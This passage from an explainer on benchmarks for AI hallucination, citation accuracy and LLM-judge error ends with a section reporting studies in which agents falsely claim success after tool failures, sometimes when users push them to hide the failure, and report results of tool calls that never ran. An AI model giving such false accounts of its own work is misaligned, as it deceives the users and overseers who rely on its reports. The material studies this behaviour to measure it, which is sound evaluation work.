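The graders for the four columns aren't equally reliable either. To choose the Grounding judges, Cheng and colleagues compared candidates with human ratings of 320 replies. Their figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught about half of the replies that people had found ungrounded, and GPT-5 about two-thirds. Gemini 2.5 Flash also rejected 17% of the replies that people had accepted, and GPT-5 rejected 27%. Matching a name against a stored name is much easier than judging whether a reply is grounded. For Parametric,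 the grader is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also drafted the answers that people then checked. The rankings stayed the same when Cheng and colleagues used a panel that included models from OpenAI and xAI, which is some evidence that the grader doesn't favour Google's models.

### BrowseComp: hard to find, easy to check

SimpleQA became too easy for agents with search because a single query often finds the answer. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI designed *BrowseComp* to avoid this. Its question writers started with a fact, then described it through several clues that are each too broad to search for on their own. One question asks for the title of a paper from a particular conference, published between 2018 and 2023, whose first author studied at Dartmouth College and whose fourth author studied at the University of Pennsylvania. An agent might have to look through the biographies of hundreds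 of authors to find it, but someone who already has the title can check it in a few minutes.

The set has 1,266 questions. When the set launched in April 2025, GPT-4o with browsing answered 1.9% of them correctly, while Deep Research, an OpenAI agent trained for long searches, answered about half.

A question writer who works backwards from a paper knows that it fits the clues but can't easily rule out a second one, so an agent could find a valid answer and still be marked wrong. These answers are very hard to guess, though. FACTS Search, by contrast, includes a question about how many solo albums a celebrity had released by a certain date, and the stored answer is "Two". An agent could get that right without searching, which weakens the question's task validity.

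### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) returns to testing memory alone, but its score penalises wrong answers. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics across business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An agent built on GPT-5 turned facts from authoritative sources into questions, then revised or dropped the unclear ones. For example, its first draft of one question was "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Many cases would fit, so the agent specified a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Automation makes the set easy to extend, though Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may suit related models. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources are American or British.

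The model gets the topic and the question, but no tools. Its instructions are to reply with only the answer, or to admit that it doesn't know, because admitting this is better than being wrong. The instructions don't state the penalty for a wrong answer, so they fall short of an open rubric.

An LLM judge sorts the replies into four groups. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the stored answer is 24.8, a reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The rules for borderline replies affect what counts as a hallucination. If a model says it doesn't know but mentions two possible names, one of them right, the judge marks the reply as not attempted. If the stored answer is software version 1.5.0 and the model writes "1.5", the judge records an error.

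With *c* correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions, the net score is

100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

The AA-Omniscience Index runs from −100 to 100. It gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, then multiplies the average by 100. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 and only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always abstained would have ranked fourth.

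Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro reached 13 within weeks. Gemini 3.1 Pro later led on the same 6,000 questions with 33, according to an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience*. GPT-6 Astra then took the lead with 44.

### Removing easy questions and hiding the rest

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the set with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that no longer distinguish between models because nearly all of them answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions in the new version, half the original number. Most models score lower on the new version, even though they haven't changed.

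The change affects some metrics more than others. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its accuracy is 60% and its net score is 40. Now remove 30 of the questions it answered correctly. Accuracy falls to 43% and the net score to 14, but the model still answers wrongly, rather than abstaining, on half of the questions it doesn't get right. Accuracy and net scores are therefore not comparable across the two versions. If anything, comparing them understates recent progress. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the old set, 67%, and its successor reached 79% on the harder one.

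Artificial Analysis publishes some questions and keeps the rest private. If developers had trained models on the published answers, those models should do better on the public questions than on the private ones. The results page for the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, compares the two sets across 86 models. The correlation between public and private net scores is 0.991, and public scores average 0.2 points lower.

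This is good evidence against widespread memorisation of the public answers. The average difference is more informative than the correlation, because when 86 models range from very weak to very strong, the correlation can stay close to 1 even if one developer has inflated its public score by several points. For the original release, the researchers chose public questions on which models scored much as they did on the full set, so some of the agreement comes from that selection. The comparison also can't reveal errors that the two sets share, such as faulty answers from the same question-writing agent.

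### Fewer errors, higher hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct:

*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate is the share of a model's remaining responses that are wrong, rather than partial answers or abstentions.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads version 1.1 with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, which is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. The rate leaves out the questions the model got right, so 57% does not mean that most of its answers are false. Because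 the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between about 51% and 63%.

The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* incorrectly defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't both be true under that definition. The rate is actually wrong answers divided by all questions the model didn't answer correctly. Out of every 100 questions, the model therefore got 88% of the remaining 46 wrong, or about 40, which fits its net score of 13.

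An invented pair of models shows how far the rate can diverge from the number of errors:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Wrong share of answers given | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 4 | 1 | 91 | 4% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Model B | 30 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 40% | 20/70 = 29% |

Model A makes a fifth as many errors as Model B, but its hallucination rate is almost three times as high. Model A's rate covers only the five hardest questions in the set, while Model B's covers 70, most of which Model A can answer.

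A very weak model can therefore do well on this measure by declining to answer nearly every question. On the old question set, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%. On version 1.1, a model with 1.7 billion parameters has the third-lowest rate, 8%.

Gemini 4 Carbon, a much stronger model, has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4% with medium reasoning. Its accuracy must lie between about 45% and 66%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Carbon has the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, which gives the lower limit. For the upper limit, versions of Claude Fable 5.2 hold the top three places by net score, and the third has a score of 64. With a hallucination rate of 4.2%, Carbon would rank above that version if its accuracy exceeded about 66%.

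Within that range, Carbon gives one or two wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12 for Fable 5.2. It abstains or answers partially on at least 32, compared with about 9 for Fable 5.2. Voss's summary that Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time" overstates its errors, because the 4.2% is the share of wrong answers among only the questions Carbon didn't get right.

The reasoning setting may also affect the measured hallucination rate. Franzen's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026) reported a higher rate for Carbon than for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Six days later, the headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. The two reports may describe different configurations, because Artificial Analysis had published its launch results for the high setting, while the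 4% figure is for the medium setting.

### Which number a user needs

For someone who acts on every answer without checking it, the relevant measure is the share of given answers that are wrong, which is 4% for Model A and 40% for Model B. Model B's lower hallucination rate does not protect this user from acting on its wrong answers.

The hallucination rate matters more when an abstention triggers something useful, such as a web search or a call to a human colleague. It then shows how often the model triggers this backup when it can't answer correctly. Jackson and colleagues suggest using models with low hallucination rates in this way even if their accuracy is also low. They give the example of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%.

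The hallucination rate also matters to a user whose questions are harder than the benchmark's. Suppose a firm asks about matters so obscure that Fable 5.2 and Carbon each answer only 20 questions in 100 correctly. If their rates stayed the same, Fable 5.2 would give about 46 wrong answers and Carbon about 3. That is a large assumption, since a model may detect gaps in its knowledge more or less reliably in a new field. Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that their groupings of models hold for questions of a different difficulty.

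The net score suits only a user whose penalty is 1. At a penalty of *L*, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12*L* points. Given the bounds on Carbon's accuracy, Carbon starts to score higher at a penalty somewhere between about 1.2 and 3.5. The online shop's penalty of 3 is within that range, so the shop would need Carbon's exact accuracy to choose between them. A user with a penalty of 10 can already choose Carbon, assuming the models behave as they did in the test.

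Artificial Analysis uses yet another weighting in its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10 percentage points for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. A program that always abstained would have a net score of 0 but would still get those 5 points.

### What a short answer leaves out

A closed-book test like AA-Omniscience measures how much a model can recall and how often it abstains when it can't recall the answer. Both matter for an agent, which has to decide when to rely on memory and when to look something up. But the test never requires the agent to look anything up or combine what it finds. For example, a customer might ask a shop's agent whether they can still return, after 30 days, a sale item bought with a gift card. The answer has to reconcile three policies, and a model could know each one correctly and still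 combine them wrongly.

Short answers also show almost nothing about how the agent behaved. AA-Omniscience prompts models to leave out any explanation, so there is no account of their work to check. Agents do take actions in FACTS Search, but the grader is given only the question, the reply and the stored answer, so a correct guess of "Two" gets the same mark as an answer found through four careful searches.

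Artificial Analysis has to grade differently when the output is a piece of work. In its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, agents draft documents from case files. Graders check every document against those files, and a single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, even if the draft meets every other requirement.

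## Checking long answers and citations against sources

Suppose the online shop asks a research agent for a report on how its competitors handle returns, with a link for every fact. An answer key can't cover ten pages of findings, so the standard procedure is to extract atomic claims, find evidence for each one, judge whether the evidence supports it, and compute the share of claims that are supported.

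### From a report to a rate

An atomic claim is a single checkable statement. "Hartley's takes returns for 60 days, but it charges $5 for postage" contains two. The extractor, usually a language model, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, so "it charges $5" becomes "Hartley's charges $5 for return postage". If the real charge is $7, one of the two claims fails, whereas the whole sentence would fail if the extractor hadn't split it. Error rates therefore depend partly on how finely the extractor splits sentences, and two benchmarks can give different rates for the same report.

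A grader may check a claim against the cited page, a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, or the results of a web search. Suppose the report links to Hartley's delivery page, but the 60 days appear only on the returns page. A grader that reads only the cited page measures groundedness and fails the claim, while one that searches the web passes it and comes closer to measuring factuality.

The judge then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. Many benchmarks count the last two outcomes as failures. The failure rate is usually the number of failed claims divided by the number of checkable claims.

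This rate ignores what the report leaves out. An agent that wrote only "Hartley's accepts returns" would have a perfect score, so some benchmarks also measure coverage. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces the usual measures for citations to ALCE, a benchmark from 2023. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, so a statement without a citation lowers it. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support the statement they follow.

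### Search snippets and full pages

FActScore, introduced in 2023, split model-written biographies into atomic claims and checked them against Wikipedia. A year later, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. For each claim, a model runs five searches, using the earlier results to write each new query, and then decides whether the results support the claim.

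SAFE checks claims against search snippets, the few lines of text that appear under each link, and never opens the pages themselves. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) explains that SAFE may therefore mark a true claim as unsupported because the supporting passage is in a table, a footnote or a later section. An ambiguous snippet can also make a false claim look true.

One tested claim cited a 2016 review for the statement that leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, can contribute to a rare particle decay. SAFE found snippets that described the review in general terms and rejected the claim. A judge that opened the full text found the supporting passage and accepted it. Missing context of this kind explained half of the cases in which SAFE misjudged the content of a source and the full-text judge did not.

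The prompts from this period are also too easy for recent models. OpenAI tested its GPT-5 generation with browsing on FActScore and on LongFact, the prompt set that accompanied SAFE, and the lowest hallucination rates were between 0.6% and 1.0%. If the judge wrongly rejects one true claim in a hundred, its errors could account for the whole rate.

### HalluHard: three turns with required citations

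Fan and colleagues built HalluHard, released in February 2026, to be harder. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the questions on research papers come from obscure papers with 5 to 30 citations. After the first reply, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources where they are used.

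A cited source must exist, and every detail given about it, such as the year or page number, must be right. The source must also support the whole claim. In one failure, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

The judge searches for up to five rounds and stops when it has enough evidence. It opens web pages and PDFs, picks out up to about 1,500 words of relevant text, and passes them to GPT-5-mini for a verdict. If a technical fault blocks access to the source, the judge doesn't record a hallucination. Fan and colleagues limited the cost by using 100 opening questions from each of the three domains with citations and checking up to five claims per reply. Programming replies rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for packages and functions that don't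 exist, and a single one fails the whole reply.

The two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search had these hallucination rates, in per cent:

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
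| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average of any configuration, about 30%, compared with 60% without search. These averages combine a share of claims in three domains with a share of replies in the fourth. In only the three domains with citations, search reduced the model's rate from about 71% to 31%.

Search fixed invented references much better than it fixed unsupported content. On the research questions, it cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims that failed the reference test from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that failed the content test from 83.9% to 29.5%. A claim with a bad reference normally fails the content test too, so in about 22% of claims Opus 4.5 with search cited a real paper that didn't fully support what it wrote, compared with about 45% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Fan and colleagues attribute part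 of this problem to the search tools, which returned links to PDFs that the models couldn't open. A harness with a PDF reader might lower the rate.

In the three domains with citations, error rates rose in later turns of a conversation. On research questions, between 4% and 20% of a model's incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. In programming, error rates fell because follow-up questions tended to narrow the task to fixing one function.

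### Should the test allow search?

Fan and colleagues define a hallucination as output that neither the model's training data nor the documents it is given support. Testing without search isolates support from the training data. Nobody outside the developer can inspect that data, so Fan and colleagues use citations as a substitute. If a model gives an accurate reference and the source contains the claim, the model probably learned the claim from that source. They reject what they call the common belief that web search can resolve hallucinations, and their results with search support this view. They still conclude that models should rely on search for questions about niche facts.

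The test without search asks a model to produce exact citations from memory for every factual statement. A model that gives a correct medical recommendation with the wrong publication year fails, so the 60% does not mean that 60% of its statements were false. It is a better measure of how often the model invents citations when it can't look them up, which can still matter if an agent's search tool breaks.

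For the shop's research agent, the relevant results are those with search. The results without search would have misled a buyer, because GPT-5.2-thinking has the lower average rate without search but Opus 4.5 has the lower one with it. The comparison with search covers only these two models. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned, and the open-weight models had no built-in search in their interfaces. The newest models in the study date from December 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

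### How judge errors change the rate

Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking the HalluHard judge by hand on just over 120 atomic claims from ten replies to research questions. The judge matched the students' consensus on whether the source supported the claim in 87.9% of cases, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, a difference of about seven claims. The students agreed with each other on 92.5%. In a second check, on 100 legal claims, one annotator agreed with the judge's content verdicts 86% of the time, but the annotator was reviewing verdicts the judge had already given, which can encourage agreement.

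Most of the disagreements were about how strict to be. In one case, a model credited a psychology book with the advice to guide struggling students through questions, and added sample questions about physics. The judge rejected the claim because the samples weren't in the book. Another AI judge treated them as fair illustrations, and the humans agreed. Neither view is obviously wrong, so some of the measured error comes from an unclear standard.

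When researchers know how often a judge errs, they can correct the rate. Let π be the true share of bad claims. The judge's sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of bad claims it catches, and its specificity, *Sp*, is the share of good claims it accepts. The observed rate *r* combines the bad claims it catches with the good ones it wrongly rejects:

*r* = π*Se* + (1 − π)(1 − *Sp*), so π = (*r* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

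If a judge correctly labels 88% of supported claims and 88% of unsupported ones, and it labels 30% of all claims unsupported, the true unsupported rate is (0.30 − 0.12)/0.76, or about 24%. The observed rate is too high because supported claims outnumber unsupported ones here, so the judge wrongly rejects more claims than it wrongly accepts.

An agreement rate of 88% means that 12 of every 100 verdicts are wrong, but it doesn't show how many of those are false alarms and how many are missed errors. If the observed error rate is 30%, the true rate could be anywhere from 18%, if all 12 are false alarms, to 42%, if all 12 are missed errors. Readers can't narrow that range when a benchmark publishes only a single agreement figure, and the small number of claims checked adds further uncertainty.

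Judge error matters less for comparing two models if the judge errs equally often on both. Correcting for the errors then widens the gap between the models without changing their order. With sensitivity and specificity at 88%, the eight-point gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking with search becomes about 10.5 points. The order could still be wrong if the judge wrongly rejects one model's statements more often, for instance because that model paraphrases its sources more freely.

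### CiteAudit and corrections that do not transfer

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the full breakdown of judge errors, so the correction can be tried on real data. The benchmark covers a simpler question than HalluHard does. It tests whether a checker can tell genuine academic references from fake ones, but not whether the cited work supports the sentence that cites it. A reference counts as fake if no such work exists or if its title, authors or other details don't match the record.

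The benchmark has two sets of references. For the first, Shi and colleagues took genuine references and made 2,500 fakes, for example by swapping a keyword in a title or adding an author. The second comes from real manuscripts and contains 467 references with naturally occurring faults. (False citations in published documents are a subject of their own.)

On the first set, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the fakes and wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references. On the second set, it caught 78% of the fakes but wrongly flagged 1,379 (48%) of the 2,889 genuine references. References in real manuscripts are often incomplete or oddly formatted. Shi and colleagues also found that proprietary models didn't reliably search even when told to.

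Suppose an auditor measured GPT-5.2's error rates on the manufactured fakes and then used the model to audit the real manuscripts. It would flag 52% of the references. Correcting for the measured error rates would raise the estimate to 57%, even though the true share is 14%, because the model's false alarms appear only in the real manuscripts. A judge's sensitivity and specificity have to be measured on a hand-checked sample of the same kind of text that the benchmark grades.

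Shi and colleagues argue that their two sets behave alike because GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught 72.4% of the fake references in each. But that comparison leaves out the genuine references, of which GPTZero wrongly flagged 17% in the first set and 47% in the second.

Their own system was much more consistent across the two sets. It extracts the details of a reference, looks for evidence on the web, and checks scholarly databases if that evidence is inconclusive. It wrongly flagged 4% of genuine references in the first set and 5% in the second, and caught at least 95% of the fakes in both. But a quarter of the references it flagged in the second set were genuine, because genuine references outnumbered fakes by about six to one. An editor should therefore check the references it flags by hand.

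Other groups have tried to improve the judge. The software company Vectara has run a hallucination leaderboard since 2023 using its own small detection model. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes Vectara's newer judge, FaithJudge, which uses human-labelled examples of hallucinations to grade new replies. Small detection models remain attractive because, according to *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, they match large judges at checking whether a source supports a claim and cost a fraction as much.

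### Working links, relevant pages, unsupported facts

A reader who opens a few links in a research report will usually find that they work and lead to pages on the right topic. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), of the accounting firm PwC, tested whether such pages also support the report's claims. They gave 14 models a search tool and questions from two benchmarks, BrowseComp and DeepResearch Bench (research tasks for agents that write long reports). They then graded every citation in the reports on whether the link opened, whether the page covered the topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence citing it.

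These are the results for six of the models, in per cent of citations:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

All 11 frontier models scored above 94% for working links and above 80% for relevance, but their support rates ranged from 39% to 77%. Testing links and relevance would therefore be a poor substitute for testing support. GPT-5.4 had the highest score for working links of the six but the second-lowest support rate. The three open-source models produced a report with citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

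The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, measures groundedness. Their judge fails a citation if the page contradicts the claim, doesn't mention it or leaves the matter uncertain. A true sentence with the wrong link fails, so GPT-5.4's 47.7% doesn't mean that about half of its statements were false. The standard is fair for citations, since in all three cases a reader who follows the link can't confirm the sentence. But reporting contradictions separately would have shown how much of the problem is misinformation rather than careless linking.

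The sample also seems smaller than the 130 questions the paper reports. Success rates such as 83.3% and 16.7% are impossible with 130 questions, but all the published rates fit 30 questions per model. If each model was tested on 30 questions, Pixtral Large's scores come from five reports.

### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. The share of citations with supported facts fell for both:

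| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6 | 45.9 | 43.0 | 38.0 | 35.5 | 37.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0 | 74.4 | 69.2 | 61.2 | 61.7 | 58.7 | 57.9 |

Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model with more sources to combine more often attaches a fact to the wrong one. This is plausible, and it would matter to anyone who assumes that more thorough agents are more reliable. But the grading method could also account for some of the fall.

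The most likely contributor to the fall in measured support is the rule for sentences without a citation. The software that extracts claims applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Suppose an agent with two tool calls writes short reports with a link after every sentence, and the linked pages support 80% of the sentences. With 150 calls, it writes longer paragraphs, with three uncited sentences of its own summary before each cited one. The linked pages still support 80% of the cited sentences, but only 30% of the uncited ones. Measured support falls to (80 + 3 × 30)/4, or about 43%. Regrading the same reports using only the sentences that carry links would show how much of the fall this rule explains.

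HalluHard, by contrast, extracts only claims that come with a citation, so an agent can keep a doubtful claim out of the calculation by leaving it uncited. A report with few citations could therefore score well on HalluHard and badly in the PwC study.

The effect of truncation is harder to assess. The relevance judge receives only the first 5,000 characters of a page, perhaps 800 words. That is usually enough to identify the topic, so relevance scores shouldn't change much. Onweller and colleagues don't mention a limit for the fact-checking judge. If it had the same limit, it would fail any claim supported only later in the page, much as SAFE does. The effect could grow with the number of tool calls, because an agent that searches longer may cite longer documents and pick out finer details from them.

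The paper also doesn't report how many citations each point in the table is based on. It mentions that people reviewed between 50 and 100 of the fact judge's verdicts but gives no agreement rate, so nobody can correct the figures for judge error. GPT-5.4's fall from 79% to 17% is too large to dismiss, but we can't yet tell how much of it is due to worse citations and how much to longer paragraphs. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) addresses a further problem, finding which agent introduced a mistake when several share the work.

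### When the judge cannot see the evidence

In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) directly tested the effect of missing evidence, using judges that grade tool calls rather than reports. In one example, an agent renting a car has to pass the right vehicle ID to the booking tool, and it copies the ID correctly from an earlier search result. The ID appears at character 2,946 of that result, but the judges receive only the first 1,000 of its 8,560 characters. All four judges shown in the paper for this example rejected the correct ID.

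Seven judges were each adjusted to accept 80% of correct values overall. On a benchmark with long tool results, they accepted correct values from text they could not see 56 to 81 percentage points less often than correct values they could see.

Ma and colleagues tested whether judges are unsure when they lack evidence, using 257 cases in which an earlier tool result listed the correct value and seven wrong ones. In one version the correct value was near the top, where the judge could see it, and in the other it came after the cut. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a random correct value above a random wrong one, where 50% is a coin toss. Four judges scored between 92% and nearly 100% with the correct value in view, but between 40% and 49% with it hidden. When Ma and colleagues compared the hidden correct value only with a wrong one that remained visible,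 the scores fell to between 27% and 40%, which means the judges usually rated the visible wrong value higher.

Showing three of the judges the full record brought them back above 98% on this test. But judges also made errors when no text was missing. Tools often have default settings, which an agent should keep unless the user asks for something else. Judges accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 points less often than values from the user's request, even when they could read the tool's full description and it stated the default. They did much better when their input stated outright what the value should be.

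Ma and colleagues therefore added a second model that reads the full record without seeing the agent's choice, then writes down the value it expects and where that value comes from. With this note, the four judges scored between 98.4% and 99.6% on the cases with hidden values. However, the method depends on the note being correct, because judges also follow bad evidence. When the researchers added passages that happened to contain an agent's wrong value, three judges accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong values. The largest judge, with 27 billion parameters, accepted only two, so stronger models may make this mistake less often.

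Tool-call values are simpler than sentences in a report, and none of these judges is a frontier model. Still, a judge that reads a shortened web page can miss evidence that was cut, much as one that reads a shortened search result can. The leptoquark claim failed for this reason. A benchmark can reduce the problem by selecting the relevant passages from a page, as HalluHard does, instead of keeping only the beginning. It can also record "not found in the text supplied" separately from "contradicted", and have people recheck a sample of the "not found" claims against the whole page.

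### From claims to whole reports

Even an accurate error rate per claim can give a poor idea of how reliable a whole report is. Suppose the shop's report on its competitors contains 40 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that the report has no errors is 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 13%. Such a report would contain two errors on average. For nine in ten of these reports to have no errors, each claim would need about a 99.7% chance of being right.

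Errors are seldom independent. An agent that misreads one competitor's policy may get five related claims wrong, and HalluHard's repeated references show the same mistake recurring in later turns. Clustering leaves the average number of errors unchanged but puts them in fewer reports. In the extreme case, a 5% error rate per claim could mean that 5% of reports are wrong throughout and the other 95% have no errors. The rate per claim doesn't show how errors are distributed, so a benchmark should also publish the share of reports without any error.

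Neither figure separates serious errors from minor ones. A wrong postage charge in the shop's report is a nuisance, while a wrong statement about customers' legal right to a refund could lead the shop to break the law, but each counts as one failed claim. The legal benchmark that gives a draft zero for a single material hallucination handles this by having graders decide which hallucinations are material, and people then have to check that judgement too.

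## Controlled tests of how agents report their own actions

When the shop's research agent writes that a competitor accepts returns for 60 days, a grader can look for a web page that supports the claim. But to grade the statement "I checked all ten competitors' sites", the grader has to know what the agent did and what its tools returned.

Finding the step that caused a hallucination is hard in an ordinary trace. *AgentHallu* tests whether models can identify that step in 693 annotated traces. The best of 13 models found the right step 41.1% of the time, and only 11.6% of the time when the hallucination involved tool use. Controlled tests avoid this search because researchers fix what the agent has observed before it writes its report. They list the evidence a legitimate claim would need and check whether the report goes beyond what the agent saw.

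### Reports after a visible failure

For *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu and colleagues wrote 100 tasks in which a tool has already failed, 20 for each of five kinds of failure: a page that can't be retrieved, a missing attachment, code or a query that didn't run, a refused permission, and out-of-date data. A simulator returns the same error every time, so all models answer from the same evidence, and their skill at choosing or retrying tools doesn't affect the score.

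Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions, and people graded all 3,600 responses. The baseline instructions asked for an accurate and helpful answer. The transparency instructions also told the model not to claim without evidence that it had accessed, checked or completed something, and to disclose the problem and suggest a next step. The third set, which Zhu and colleagues call an evidence contract, required four labelled fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

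These are the false-success rates, in per cent of responses, ordered by the result with the transparency instruction:

| Model | Baseline | Transparency instruction | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5 | 20.5 | 2.0 |
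| All six | 22.8 | 9.3 | 0.8 |

Fabricated details also fell, from 28.3% of responses to 14.3% and then 0.8%. The share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 89.2% and then 98.8%, so the models didn't avoid errors by refusing to help. But the contract requires a next step, which probably makes a reply more likely to count as useful.

The instructions also change the ranking. Claude Sonnet 5 has the highest rate at baseline and the second-lowest with the transparency instruction. The baseline column doesn't apply to a team that would include such an instruction anyway. The contract changes the wording, the rules and the layout at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

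### How the mix of prompts sets the headline rate

The 100 tasks are also split equally among five styles of request. One style is neutral. In each of the other four, the user either hints at the expected answer, says the matter is urgent, forces a choice, or pushes the agent to conceal the failure. Zhu and colleagues report results by style for the three models they tested first, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Nemotron Super 3. At baseline, these models falsely claimed success in 85% of responses to forced-choice requests, but the rate was near zero for neutral, urgent and expected-answer requests.

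The overall baseline false-success rate for these three models was 28.5%. Forced-choice tasks are a fifth of all tasks, so they account for 17 points of that rate. If the three near-zero rates were exactly zero, the other 11.5 points would all come from requests to conceal the failure, and the false-success rate on those requests would be 57.5%.

A different mix of requests would give a very different overall rate of false claims. Suppose 2% of the shop's failed lookups come with a demand for a plain yes or no, 1% with a request to hide the failure, and the rest with ordinary wording. On these figures, the agent would falsely claim success in about 2.3% of failed lookups. This estimate is rough because each style of request has its own 20 tasks, and some of the difference between styles may come from the tasks' content.

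The 85% in the forced-choice result may partly measure obedience to the user's format. If a user asks whether the tests passed and will accept only "yes" or "no", an agent that never saw the results has to break the format to be truthful. Answering "yes" is still a failure of transparency, because the user will believe that the tests passed. The evidence contract may work so well because it gives the agent a place to say that it hasn't seen the results.

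The benchmark's most important gap is that every tool in it fails. An agent that answered every request with "the tool failed, please try again" would make no false claims of success, but it would be useless to the shop when the policy page loads. A required limitation field might also prompt an agent to invent a limitation when nothing went wrong. The tasks are synthetic, in English and mostly one step long. Graders didn't see which model or instructions had produced a response, but they could recognise the contract by its four fields. Zhu and colleagues report no second set of labels, so it is unknown how often another grader would have disagreed.

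Agents can also misreport the output of a tool that worked. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang gave an LLM travel agent a correct list of flights with a fixed instruction to present it, and compared the agent's output with the list over 200 trials. Errors in this kind of test include wrong times, shortened names and missing rows, and the user gets no warning of them. A fuller benchmark would include both working and failed tools, so that an agent could do well only by distinguishing between them.

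### Results from calls that never ran

An agent can also report the result of a tool it never used. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested how often 13 models did this with simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 38.5%. These rates are lower bounds, because Gurram's rule for detecting fabrication missed about a third of the cases that an LLM judge flagged.

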